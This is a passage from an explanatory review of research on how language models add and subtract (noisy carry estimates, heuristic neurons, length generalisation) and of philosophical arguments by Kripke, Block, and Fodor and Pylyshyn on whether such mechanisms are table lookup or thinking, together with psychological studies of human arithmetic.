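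Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this value with some random error, or noise, before rounding it down. An error of 0.1 doesn't change the carry when the value is 1.51. When the value is 1.02, an error of −0.03 gives 0.99, so the model loses the carry and the digit is 1 too low. Errors should therefore be common when the carry value is near a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. The measured error rates followed this pattern, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 accounted for 80% of their variation. About 93% of the wrong digits in one test were off by exactly 1. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The noise grew when the model added more numbers, reaching 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five.

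The sums that Baeumel and colleagues found difficult all have carry values close to 1, so both accounts predict trouble there. They differ in how much trouble. The last column of this table applies the noise level of 0.05 to some short sums as an illustration:

| Sum | Tens total | Carry value | One-digit lookahead | Chance of error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 252 + 163 | 11 | 1.15 | right | 0.1% |
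| 241 + 151 | 9 | 0.92 | guesses | 5% |
| 147 + 252 | 9 | 0.99 | guesses | 42% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | guesses | 34% |

A model that looks only one column ahead should get 241 + 151 wrong as often as 147 + 252, while a model with a noisy carry value should get 241 + 151 wrong much less often. Comparing many such pairs would help to distinguish the two accounts.

Wen and colleagues also used their account to correct the model. They trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum from the final layer, and another to estimate the carry value. They replaced the model's digit if it didn't match the column sum plus any carry within 0.1 of the estimate. The share of correct digits rose from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of completely correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. In a related test, supplying the true carry raised digit accuracy to 96.0%, but supplying the true column sum raised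 it only to 90.5%, so the carry seems to be the weaker part.

The correction is modest evidence for the mechanism. A probe that Wen and colleagues trained only to output the right digit did nearly as well, at 89.13%. All of these probes learned from correct values, so they may have done some of the calculation themselves. In a more direct test, Wen and colleagues pushed the model's activity along the direction that separates one carry from the next. The digit changed as expected, and a smaller push was enough when the carry value was near a threshold, though they report the push size for only four examples.

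Qwen3-4B's errors look like those of a general procedure with one imprecise step. The risk of an error depends on a quantity that combines all the columns to the right, and the model usually still has the correct column sum when it makes a mistake. If the model instead lacked a table entry for 7 + 8 + 6, it should fail whenever those digits share a column, whatever is to their right, and the wrong digit could be any digit. The errors don't show how the model performs the imprecise step. The carry value is an estimate of size, like the approximate path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and many range heuristics with fuzzy edges could supply it.

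### Sums of up to 100 digits

Larger commercial models make similar mistakes on much longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model except one that could run code became less accurate as the numbers got longer.

Most errors were of two kinds. In a borderline carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In a misalignment error, it adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places sideways. Together these accounted for 87.9% of the errors in Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% in GPT-5 and 92.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude mostly made carry errors, while the other two mostly made misalignment errors.

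The carry errors are much like human slips. Bie and colleagues assumed that a model fails at each borderline column with the same probability p, so its chance of getting through n such columns without a carry error is (1 − p)ⁿ. They then recorded where the first carry error occurred in sums with exactly 15 borderline columns. The results were often close to this prediction, although several models made fewer errors than expected at the last borderline column.

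Misalignment seems to depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while models with single-digit tokens usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits.

### Order, symbols and length

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, conclude that models add by matching patterns. They tested 12 models on numbers of up to 20 digits for three properties they think any system that has learned the rule must have: the order of the numbers shouldn't matter, nor should the symbols used for the digits, and accuracy shouldn't rise as numbers get longer.

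The test of order, which checks whether a model that gets A + B right also gets B + A right, adds little to what overall accuracy already showed. The chat version of Llama3.1-8B got A + B right and B + A wrong for 27% of 50,000 pairs, and that of Qwen2.5-7B did so for 15%. Independent errors would produce nearly the same figures. Llama answered 43% of the sums correctly, so by chance it would get the first order right and the second wrong for 0.43 × 0.57, or 25%, of pairs. For Qwen, which answered 83% correctly, the figure is 14%.

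In many models, accuracy fell for numbers of four to six digits but recovered for eight to ten. Yan and colleagues see this as a sign that models use separate heuristics for different lengths. The results for GPT-5 suggest another possible cause, since the way a model groups digits can make some lengths easier than others.

Replacing the digits with arbitrary letters hurt performance most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.81% to 7.51%, which shows that its addition depends heavily on familiar numerals. However, the model also had to translate every letter, and a translation error would make the answer wrong even if the addition was correct. Models trained in step-by-step reasoning lost less. On a measure of how well models handle carries, Llama3.3-70B fell from 75.0% to 2.4%, but a Llama 70B model with such training fell only from 68.6% to 40.8%. Some of the loss may therefore come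 from having to translate and add without writing out intermediate steps.

### Just beyond the trained length

None of these tests controlled which lengths the models had practised. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuned six fairly small models on 50,000 sums each, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. These are the results for four of them:

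| Model | Longest numbers in fine-tuning | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Accumulated single-column errors can't explain this collapse. If Lucie-7B had made errors independently in each column, its accuracy would still have been about 97% on numbers one or two digits longer. What these models learned from fine-tuning depended on the length of the numbers.

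Much of the trouble seems to come from lining up the digits. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B an extra signal marking each digit's column, its accuracy rose from 0% to 72.9% on numbers one or two digits longer, and from 0% to 34.2% on numbers three or four digits longer. The signal contained no instructions for adding or carrying, so the model may have learned much about adding columns but been unable to find the right columns in longer numbers. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate reading longer numbers from applying the rule to them.

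Better information about the sum didn't help the model add longer numbers either. After ordinary fine-tuning, a probe could recover the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B only 12.7% of the time. Additional training on the structure of numbers raised this to 84.8%, but the model still got almost no sums right with numbers three or four digits longer. So a model can have a Fourier feature for the last digit and still be unable to add longer numbers. Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, likewise found that fine-tuning created a new mechanism for difficult sums, but that this mechanism still didn't work well on longer numbers.

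### Plus and quus

Barman and colleagues connect their results with an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and who now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

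By that rule, the answer should be 5. All the person's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. They also fit infinitely many other rules that differ from addition elsewhere, so we can't tell from those answers which rule the person was following.

Barman and colleagues argue that we can't settle which rule the person was following by saying they were disposed to answer 125 all along, because we have no better reason to call this a disposition to add than a disposition to follow some quus-like rule. A disposition also determines only what someone would say, whereas Kripke asked what they ought to say. His own solution appeals to a community whose members accept or correct the person's answers.

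For language models, the training data corresponds to the past answers. Barman and colleagues conclude that no finite test can establish that a model has acquired the rule for addition, even if the test includes longer numbers than the training data. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the collapse in their experiments. If the models had added 100-digit numbers perfectly, their answers would still have fitted a rule that differs from addition starting at 101 digits. The argument also applies to people, so it can't show that language models in particular lack the rule.

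### Whether the mechanism settles the rule

A network's internals provide evidence about which rule it follows, beyond the evidence from its past answers. A network that computes quus needs some way to detect numbers of 57 or more, and researchers can look for one. The formula that closely matched the output of Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, has no special case, which counts against many of the strange rules that would fit the training sums equally well.

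Kripke questioned whether a machine's workings determine which function it computes, partly because every machine is finite. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can't add larger numbers, so its mechanism fits "addition" and "addition up to 99,999,999" equally well. A language model can likewise read only a limited amount of text. To say that either follows the rule for all numbers, we have to imagine a larger version, and we could enlarge it in more than one way.

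The other difficulty is that machines malfunction. Qwen3-4B might lose a carry, for example, because its estimate slips from 1.02 to 0.99. From a complete description of the network, we could predict the wrong digit just as we could predict the right ones, but nothing in the description would tell us which was a mistake. To treat the lost carry as noise in an otherwise correct calculation, as Wen and colleagues do, we need a standard from outside the network, such as the answers that people accept as correct.

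This returns to Kripke's appeal to a community. Barman and colleagues argue that a speaker takes part in a continuing practice of correction, while a model under test is only compared with a fixed set of judgments. That contrast holds during testing, but training also corrects a model's answers, and developers can continue the training.

Internal evidence can still help researchers decide between a table, a set of heuristics and an algorithm without answering Kripke. They only need to know which description predicts the network's behaviour, including its errors, on sums they haven't tried. The noisy carry value predicts this behaviour for Qwen3-4B, whether or not anything inside the model makes addition the rule it ought to follow.

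### Written working and code

Writing out the steps removes much of the difficulty with carries, because a model that works from right to left can read each carry instead of anticipating it. The whole procedure is then an algorithm, even if the model gets each column's digit from a small table or a set of heuristics. Small transformers that learn to write out their steps, and that receive signals for lining up the digits, can add longer numbers, and more of them at once, than they saw in training.

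The model still has to carry out every written step correctly. Barman and colleagues gave several models a rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out each step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. Even with five digits, only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct answers had fully correct steps. In the other 66, the model reached the right sum despite errors in its steps, so written steps aren't always a faithful record of how a model got its answer.

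Running code is much more reliable, because an ordinary program does the adding. When it could run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to 100% accuracy on numbers of up to 100 digits in tests by Bie and colleagues. Its few errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. A model with such a tool can add long numbers whatever mechanism it has for short ones, so we can't infer that mechanism from its success.

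The newest commercial models in these tests date from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors. Studies of internal mechanisms are even less current. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they mostly cover open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and short sums that the model answers without writing out steps. Wen and colleagues studied longer sums, but only in models that read one digit at a time. Researchers have largely not studied the internal mechanisms that the leading models of late 2026 use to add in a single pass, or to combine that ability with long written reasoning.

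## Whether any of this is table lookup

A model that adds well up to a certain size of number and fails beyond it behaves as a lookup table would, but so does a calculator that runs out of digits. A plain table of sums has several properties, and a mechanism can have some of them without the others. Such a table:

- has a separate entry for every input
- reads one entry at a time
- gives no correct answer, except by luck, for a pair it doesn't store
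- produces no intermediate result for later steps to use
- needs storage in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

In the comparison below, "yes" means that a mechanism resembles a plain table in that respect.

| Property | Memorizing phase | Clock circuit | Bag of heuristics | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entry for every input | not in separate neurons | no | no | only for pairs of last digits |
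| One entry at a time | no | no | no | no |
| Fails on pairs it doesn't store | yes | no | probably not | probably not |
| No intermediate result | probably | no | disputed | no |
| Storage grows with the number of pairs | probably | no | unknown | not for last digits |

Even the memorizing phase doesn't fully match a plain table. The network in Nanda and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* had 512 MLP neurons and learned about 3,830 training sums, so it can't have had a neuron for each. In that phase it resembled a table because it could answer the sums it had trained on and few others. All four mechanisms spread their work over many parts, so the test of unstored pairs is more informative than the first two tests.

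The Clock circuit resembles a table least. It computes the point for a + b before it scores any answers, and its storage grows with the number of inputs rather than the number of input pairs. With five frequencies and two coordinates for each, it stores 1,130 values for the 113 inputs and another 1,130 for the 113 answers, while a full table needs 12,769 entries. With ten times as many inputs, the table would need a hundred times as many entries, but the Clock would need only ten times as many values, plus some for a few extra frequencies.

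Claude's last-digit path needs at most 55 entries, however large the numbers are. Its path for the size of the sum might need many more as the numbers get larger. If it stored an entry for each pair of intervals five numbers wide, it would need 400 entries for numbers up to 99 and 40,000 for numbers up to 999. The published tests stop at 99, so they don't show whether the path grows this way.

The test of intermediate results is hardest to apply to the bag of heuristics. Transferring a sum between tasks in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that such a result exists, but finding one with a probe would not have been enough. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a transformer to report one digit of a number in a given base. To get the tens digit of 347, the obvious method is to divide by 10, drop the remainder to get 34, and take the last digit, 4. Probes could recover intermediate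 values of this kind, but a network can represent a value without using it in its computation.

### Counting sums and neurons

For addition with answers up to 999, a plain table would be large. There are s + 1 ordered pairs of whole numbers that add up to s (for 2, they are 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 2 + 0), so the total number of pairs is

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,000 = 500,500

Nikankin and colleagues kept most of Llama3-8B's performance on addition with only 3,200 neurons in the later layers, or one neuron for every 156 pairs of numbers. They chose and tested those neurons on numbers up to 300, but even that smaller range has 90,601 additions, about 28 per neuron.

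The neurons' rules also overlap. A rule for sums from 150 to 180 covers 5,146 of the 500,500 pairs, and a rule for sums ending in 3 covers 49,900. If every neuron covered 5,146 pairs, the average pair would fall under 33 neurons.

These counts don't rule out that the model memorized the sums. The memorizing network learned more than seven training sums per neuron. The number of neurons is also a poor measure of storage capacity, because each neuron has many weights. In Llama3-8B, a neuron has three sets of 4,096 weights, so the 3,200 neurons have about 39 million. An answer from 0 to 999 takes about 10 bits to specify, so all 500,500 answers take about 5 million bits. That is about one bit for every eight weights, so the neurons probably have room for the whole table.

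What the neurons respond to is better evidence against a table. A network that stored each sum as an unrelated fact would not need a neuron that responds the same way to 100 + 60 and 3 + 157. Llama3-8B has many such neurons, so it uses regularities of addition. But that doesn't prove it has an algorithm, because compressing a table of sums would use the same regularities.

### Answers to sums the model never saw

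A model that reliably gets unseen sums right can't just be looking up answers in a table, but it could be guessing from neighbouring entries. If it has stored 225 + 68 = 293 and 227 + 68 = 295, it can average them to get 294 for 226 + 68. A good test therefore needs questions where similar examples don't help.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses such a test, though not for ordinary addition. It builds problems from two operations in a row and holds one pair of operations out of training at a time. A method that copies answers from the most similar training examples scored 0% on all 49 held-out pairs, so a network that succeeds on them must be doing something other than this kind of copying. An equally clean test on a large language model would require knowing which sums its training text contained.

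Small networks can also learn both a general method and a set of stored answers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on four-digit additions, some of which had wrong answers. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. After 4,000 training steps, the models gave the correct sum for nearly all of the problems with wrong answers, although they had only seen the wrong ones. After about 5,000 steps, they began to memorize the wrong answers, and by the end they reproduced them while still getting unseen sums right. The models learned the general method before they memorized, the reverse of the order in the network that learned to add modulo 113.

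A model that solves unseen sums may still fail on slightly larger numbers. A small model in *Too Big to Think* (2025) solved unseen single-digit problems such as 5 + 7 perfectly. When at least one of the numbers was between 10 and 19, it got 0% of additions and 4.75% of subtractions right. The paper calls this narrow extrapolation and reports that larger models, given the same task, tended to memorize the training data. This shows that the small model had no general procedure for addition. But it doesn't show that the model was using a table, because a table of its training examples would also have failed on 5 + 7.

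### Common and rare numbers

If a language model stores sums from its training text, it should do better on the ones that appear there often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in GPT-J in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. The model's training text is public, so they could count how often each number appeared. They then asked the model to add or multiply two numbers, one below 100 and the other from 1 to 50, with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt.

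They averaged the model's accuracy for each first number over many second numbers, then compared the most common tenth of first numbers with the least common tenth. With two or more worked examples, GPT-J got 88–91% of additions right, with a gap of 15–17 percentage points between the two groups. It got 36–43% of multiplications right, with a gap of 71–78 points. Accuracy for 24 and 23 differed by more than 20 points, although they are about equally hard to multiply by.

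Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason about numbers should do about equally well on common and rare ones. They don't claim that frequency causes the gap in accuracy, and it could have other causes. For example, small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply. Even the "rare" numbers in the test were common in absolute terms, appearing millions of times.

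The gap was wider when they counted how often both numbers appeared within a few words of each other. With 16 examples, it was 27 points for addition, compared with 16 points when they counted only the first number. A table of pairs would produce this result, but so would a model that represents rare numbers less accurately, because a rare pair often contains two rare numbers. Two numbers can also appear close together without anyone adding them, as in dates and prices.

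One task suggests that the effect can disappear. When GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, it reached 99.6% accuracy with eight examples and showed no gap, partly because a model that gets nearly everything right can't have a large one.

The heuristic neurons and the number helix that researchers later found in GPT-J make a table of pairs less likely. Frequency could still affect such a mechanism, for example if training places common numbers more precisely on the circles. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) still treats frequency as an effect that experiments on numerical answers must control for, along with how a model splits numbers into tokens.

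### Removing the weights used for memorized text

Another approach is to remove a model's memorized text and see whether it can still do arithmetic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights change in a particular direction. Average curvature is high for directions that many texts rely on and low for those that matter only for a single memorized passage, because changing the latter has a large effect on that passage but almost none on other text.

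The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens and removed the low-curvature directions from the MLP weights in three late layers. The edited model kept these shares of its original accuracy:

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Facts the model has to remember | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
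| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The damage to mathematics was quite specific. On one broad exam, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word until the final sum. For 20 + 80 + 160, the original model correctly answered 260, and the edited one answered 220.

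Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the sums, or that precise calculation may need directions the model uses for little else. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations, because low average curvature shows only that few texts depend on a direction. Most text contains no arithmetic, so a Clock circuit that was active only for sums could also have low curvature.

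The size of the loss in arithmetic is some evidence against table lookup. If the model stored sums the way it stores passages, it should have lost nearly all of its arithmetic along with its recitation, but it kept about two-thirds or more. It may still store sums the way it stores facts, since its recall of facts fell almost as much as its arithmetic.

The edited model's wrong answers could help settle this. If the edit removed entries from a table, the model should get scattered sums wrong, and its wrong answers should have no particular relation to the right ones. If the edit damaged circles or digit neurons, the model should make characteristic errors, such as GPT-2-XL's errors of 10, 50 or 100. The answer 220 fits the second case, since only its tens digit is wrong, but it is only one example.

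### Tables inside algorithms

Almost every algorithm contains a table, so finding one among a mechanism's parts doesn't settle whether the whole mechanism is a table. School addition relies on 100 memorized sums of two digits, or 55 if order doesn't matter. Those sums are enough to add numbers of any length because the procedure reuses them in every column.

The Clock circuit contains tables too. Its embedding matrix has one row for each number, and the network reads the angles for 17 from the row for 17 without calculating them. Its output weights hold the cosine and sine of the angle for each possible answer. The network calculates only between these two tables, where it combines the angles for a and b.

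Lookup can be essential to an algorithm. The network in *Assign and Add* (2026) adds numbers that may be written as variables, such as a + b after a = 17 and b = 25. It has to find the value of each variable before adding, and it gets over 98% of test problems right. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes how transformers can use table lookup to simulate a Turing machine, the abstract computer that theorists use to define what an algorithm can do. The simulation looks up the last value the machine wrote at a given place on its tape. A Turing machine's program is also a finite table, which lists what to do for each combination of internal state and symbol.

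The bag of heuristics adds up the contributions of many neurons. That is a calculation, but it doesn't make the whole bag an algorithm for addition, because the memorizing network also adds up its neurons' outputs, as does every network with an MLP layer. Even looking up an answer in a paper table involves steps, since the user has to find the right row and column.

So the label "table lookup" makes most sense for a whole mechanism in relation to a particular task. Claude seems to use table lookup for the last digit of 6 + 9, but not for the whole of 36 + 59. The same is true of a child who remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 and uses it to work out 36 + 59 on paper.

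### Whether the bag is a table of patterns

A defender of the table view can accept all this and still call the bag of heuristics a table for addition, with patterns as entries instead of pairs. The key-value reading of MLP layers describes each neuron as a stored entry, and Nikankin and colleagues call the heuristics memorized. An entry such as "if the difference is between 150 and 180, favour the numbers from 150 to 180" covers thousands of problems, but it still fits on one line of a table. Any MLP layer adds up its matching entries, whatever the task, so this step is no reason to say that the model works out the sum.

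This view also explains why the known heuristics don't extend to larger numbers. Larger numbers would need new entries, whereas school addition reuses the same digit sums. The bag of heuristics could therefore be a compressed table, which has far fewer entries than a plain one but depends just as much on what training has put into it.

The best reply is that finding the right entry already requires arithmetic. Nothing in the text "226 − 68 =" indicates that the difference is between 150 and 180. A neuron can respond to that fact only if its own weights, or earlier layers, combine the sizes of the two numbers. Suppose that the vector at the equals sign has one direction for the size of the first number and another for the size of the second. A neuron with equal and opposite weights for the two directions receives

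226 − 68 = 158

and can respond because 158 is above a threshold of 150. A further threshold, in the same neuron or an earlier one, can stop it from responding above 180. In a real network the values would be approximate, but the neuron would still be subtracting. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary only has to compare spellings.

The entries also do not contain the final answer. Ten rules for last digits and a hundred rules for ranges of ten numbers are enough to identify any answer from 0 to 999, but no rule identifies an answer alone, so the model has to combine them for each problem.

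The reply is more convincing for the size of an answer than for its last digit. A neuron can estimate size by adding or subtracting two quantities, but last digits return to 0 after 9, and Claude appears to handle them with stored pairs. Llama may calculate them, since the neurons known to be involved are too few to store every pair. The mix of lookup and calculation among the heuristics may therefore differ between models.

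Researchers could compare equally accurate models that represent different ranges of numbers as single tokens. If the range doubles, a table of pairs needs about four times as many entries. A set of rules for ranges of fixed width needs about twice as many rules, and the number of rules for last digits stays the same. Counting the important neurons of each kind in each model would show how much of the bag of heuristics grows like a table.

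## Whether an ensemble of heuristics can count as thinking

Even if a bag of heuristics isn't a lookup table, it doesn't necessarily think, since most machines aren't lookup tables and don't think either. "Thinking" can also mean either a particular act, as when someone thinks out 226 − 68, or a general capacity, as when biologists ask whether octopuses think. Evidence about how a model does one calculation bears directly on whether it thought out that calculation, but only indirectly on whether it can think in general.

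### The machine that stores every conversation

The best-known argument that lookup isn't thought is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block wanted to refute the idea behind the Turing test, that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person might type. He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

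Two people can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words. So a large team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one side's replies make sense, and store them in a machine. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

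This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, so an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is. The same kind of machine is easy to build for arithmetic, since a table of all the sums with answers up to 999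 needs only 500,500 entries.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows this. If so, the example gives us no reason to look inside a network. The reply is harder to apply to sums alone, because a complete table and a calculating machine would give the same answers.

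### What Block leaves open

Block's argument rules out the idea that a capacity for sensible replies is enough for intelligence, and it rules out intelligence in any machine that only searches a stored list. It doesn't establish what kind of processing would be enough. Block writes that his machine lacks "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he can't say much more.

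Block does not require an intelligent machine to work as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument is also compatible with an intelligent being looking some things up. A network that adds in an unfamiliar way, partly by using small tables, could therefore be intelligent by his standards.

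One passage in Block is less favorable to the idea that heuristics can count as thinking. He considers shrinking his machine by storing fewer conversations and adding a "bag of tricks" from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block suggests that many such tricks could reduce the memory the machine needs without making it any smarter.

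Heuristic neurons differ from tricks of this kind, although a critic could equate them. ELIZA would have asked the same question about the father whatever the person had said about him, whereas a neuron for differences between 150 and 180 responds to a fact about the two numbers that helps determine the answer.

The replies of Block's machine only echo its programmers, but Block says in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary. By that reasoning, only the way a network uses its heuristics matters, and it doesn't help that the network learned them in training instead of having a programmer write them.

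### The argument against heuristics

The argument that a bag of heuristics doesn't think has three premises:

1. To think out a sum, a system has to work out the answer.
2. Applying memorized pattern rules isn't working out an answer.
3. A bag of heuristics only applies memorized pattern rules.

It follows that a model that adds with a bag of heuristics doesn't think out its sums.

Thinking through a particular sum means, almost by definition, working out the answer. But a thinker doesn't have to work out every answer. Someone who hears "2 + 3" and simply knows that the answer is 5 hasn't worked anything out, but is still a thinker.

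It is uncertain whether language models do arithmetic only by applying pattern rules. That description fits division in Llama3-8B better than addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where researchers can move a stored sum from one task to another. Even if it fit every operation, the argument that the models aren't thinking would still depend on its weakest claim, that applying memorized rules isn't working out an answer.

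Column subtraction is itself a set of memorized rules, such as "if the top digit is smaller, borrow from the next column", and a pupil who applies these rules to 226 − 68 works out the answer. So a model can also use memorized rules and still work out an answer. The objection would have to be that the model memorized the answer itself, but no heuristic neuron contains the answer 158.

A defender of the argument can reply that each step of column subtraction produces a result that the next step needs, and the whole procedure is guaranteed to succeed, while pattern rules only accumulate evidence. This is a better objection, but it is about how the rules are structured and no longer about memorization.

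### The demand for structure

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic case that thought needs structure. They were criticizing connectionism, an approach in psychology that models the mind as a network of simple connected units. They argued that thoughts are built from reusable parts, as sentences are built from words, and that mental processes depend on how the parts fit together.

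In one argument about how many thoughts a person could have, Fodor and Pylyshyn say that knowing a language lets a person understand an unbounded number of sentences, just as knowing addition supports an unbounded number of sums, even though people understand only a finite number of sentences in a lifetime. As evidence, they note that people do better with more time or a pencil and paper. This suggests that people already had the knowledge and were limited by memory or attention. It also excludes what they call inappropriate tricks, such as storing all the pairs that define a function.

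A Turing machine keeps its program separate from its memory, so an engineer can give it more tape without changing what it computes. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this is impossible in a network, because adding units changes the connections. This fairly describes a language model in a single pass, which has a fixed number of layers. But a model that writes out its working can use more text without any change to its weights, so the text serves as its tape. Models often do better this way, as people do with pencil and paper.

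Fodor and Pylyshyn's other main argument, which doesn't depend on large numbers of thoughts, starts from the observation that mental abilities come in families. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorizing a huge phrase book could easily understand one sentence but not the other, since they could learn one entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind made of unrelated abilities "punctate" and say that there are no such minds. They call the connections between real abilities "systematicity" and explain them by saying that related thoughts are made of the same parts.

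The strongest case against counting a bag of heuristics as thinking is that its abilities need not extend to similar problems. A person who understands subtraction and can do 226 − 68 can also do 227 − 68 or 268 − 26. But training that gives a network a neuron for differences between 150 and 180 need not give it one for differences between 180 and 210. The network could then have gaps that no one who understood subtraction would have. The objection applies even to a network without gaps, because their absence would be a lucky result of training and not a consequence of how the network represents numbers.

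But Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that people learn some things piecemeal. They say the phrase book is a good model of how we learn vocabulary, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Number facts are like vocabulary. Many people know 6 × 6 at once but hesitate over 7 × 8. Only the way people combine such items has to be systematic. A bag of heuristics does combine its rules in a general way, by adding up their support for each answer, and it starts from the same vector for 226 whichever number comes next. Whether that is enough structure depends on how evenly the rules cover the possible sums, which researchers can measure.

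Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, questioned the contrast between networks and structure. They pointed out that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations in networks, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

In *Systematicity redux*, Brian McLaughlin (2009) describes the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If their networks can't explain systematicity, connectionists have no adequate theory of the mind. If the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought, connectionists have no alternative to the theory Fodor and Pylyshyn defended. The dilemma matters to psychologists who want a rival theory, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether a network thinks, because a network that implemented structured thought would have it.

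### How people do small sums

Most psychologists believe that adults remember the answers to small sums rather than always working them out by rule, which weakens the argument against counting heuristics as thinking. Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot review the history of this belief in *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (2013). In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman found that first-grade children took about 410 milliseconds longer to add two numbers for each unit in the smaller one. The children seemed to count up from the larger number, so that for 2 + 4 they counted "4, 5, 6".

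In adults, the increase was only 20 milliseconds per unit, which seemed too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults remember the answer about 95% of the time and count when memory fails. If counting takes about 400 milliseconds per unit and happens 5% of the time, the average increase is 0.05 × 400 = 20 milliseconds per unit.

Mistakes in multiplication also suggest that adults recall memorised facts. When they get a simple product wrong, they usually give the answer to a neighbouring problem in the times tables, such as 48 (6 × 8) for 7 × 8. Someone who slipped while repeatedly adding 8 would be more likely to give a number that isn't in the tables.

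The psychologist Robert Siegler studied how children choose between remembering and calculating. In a model he published with Jeff Shrager in 1984, a child links each problem to several answers, including wrong ones from earlier miscounting. The child gives the most strongly linked answer if the link is strong enough, and otherwise uses a slower method such as counting. With practice, the link to the right answer grows stronger than the others, and the child counts less. Siegler also found that the same child may use different methods for the same problem at different times.

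Adults mix methods too. In a 1996 study by Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues, adults reported remembering the answer for more than 80% of small additions but only 47% of larger ones, excluding doubles such as 8 + 8. For the rest, they used methods such as turning 7 + 4 into 7 + 3 + 1.

Barrouillet and Thevenot dispute that adults recall the answers to even the smallest sums from memory. They analysed how long 91 adults took to solve the 16 additions from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4, with six attempts at each. Except for doubles, which were faster, the times rose steadily as either number increased, from 676 milliseconds for 1 + 2 to 752 for 3 + 4. They propose that adults still count, but that years of practice have made the counting fast and automatic. The times rose more steeply for people with less working memory, as expected if counting has several steps and each step takes those people slightly longer.

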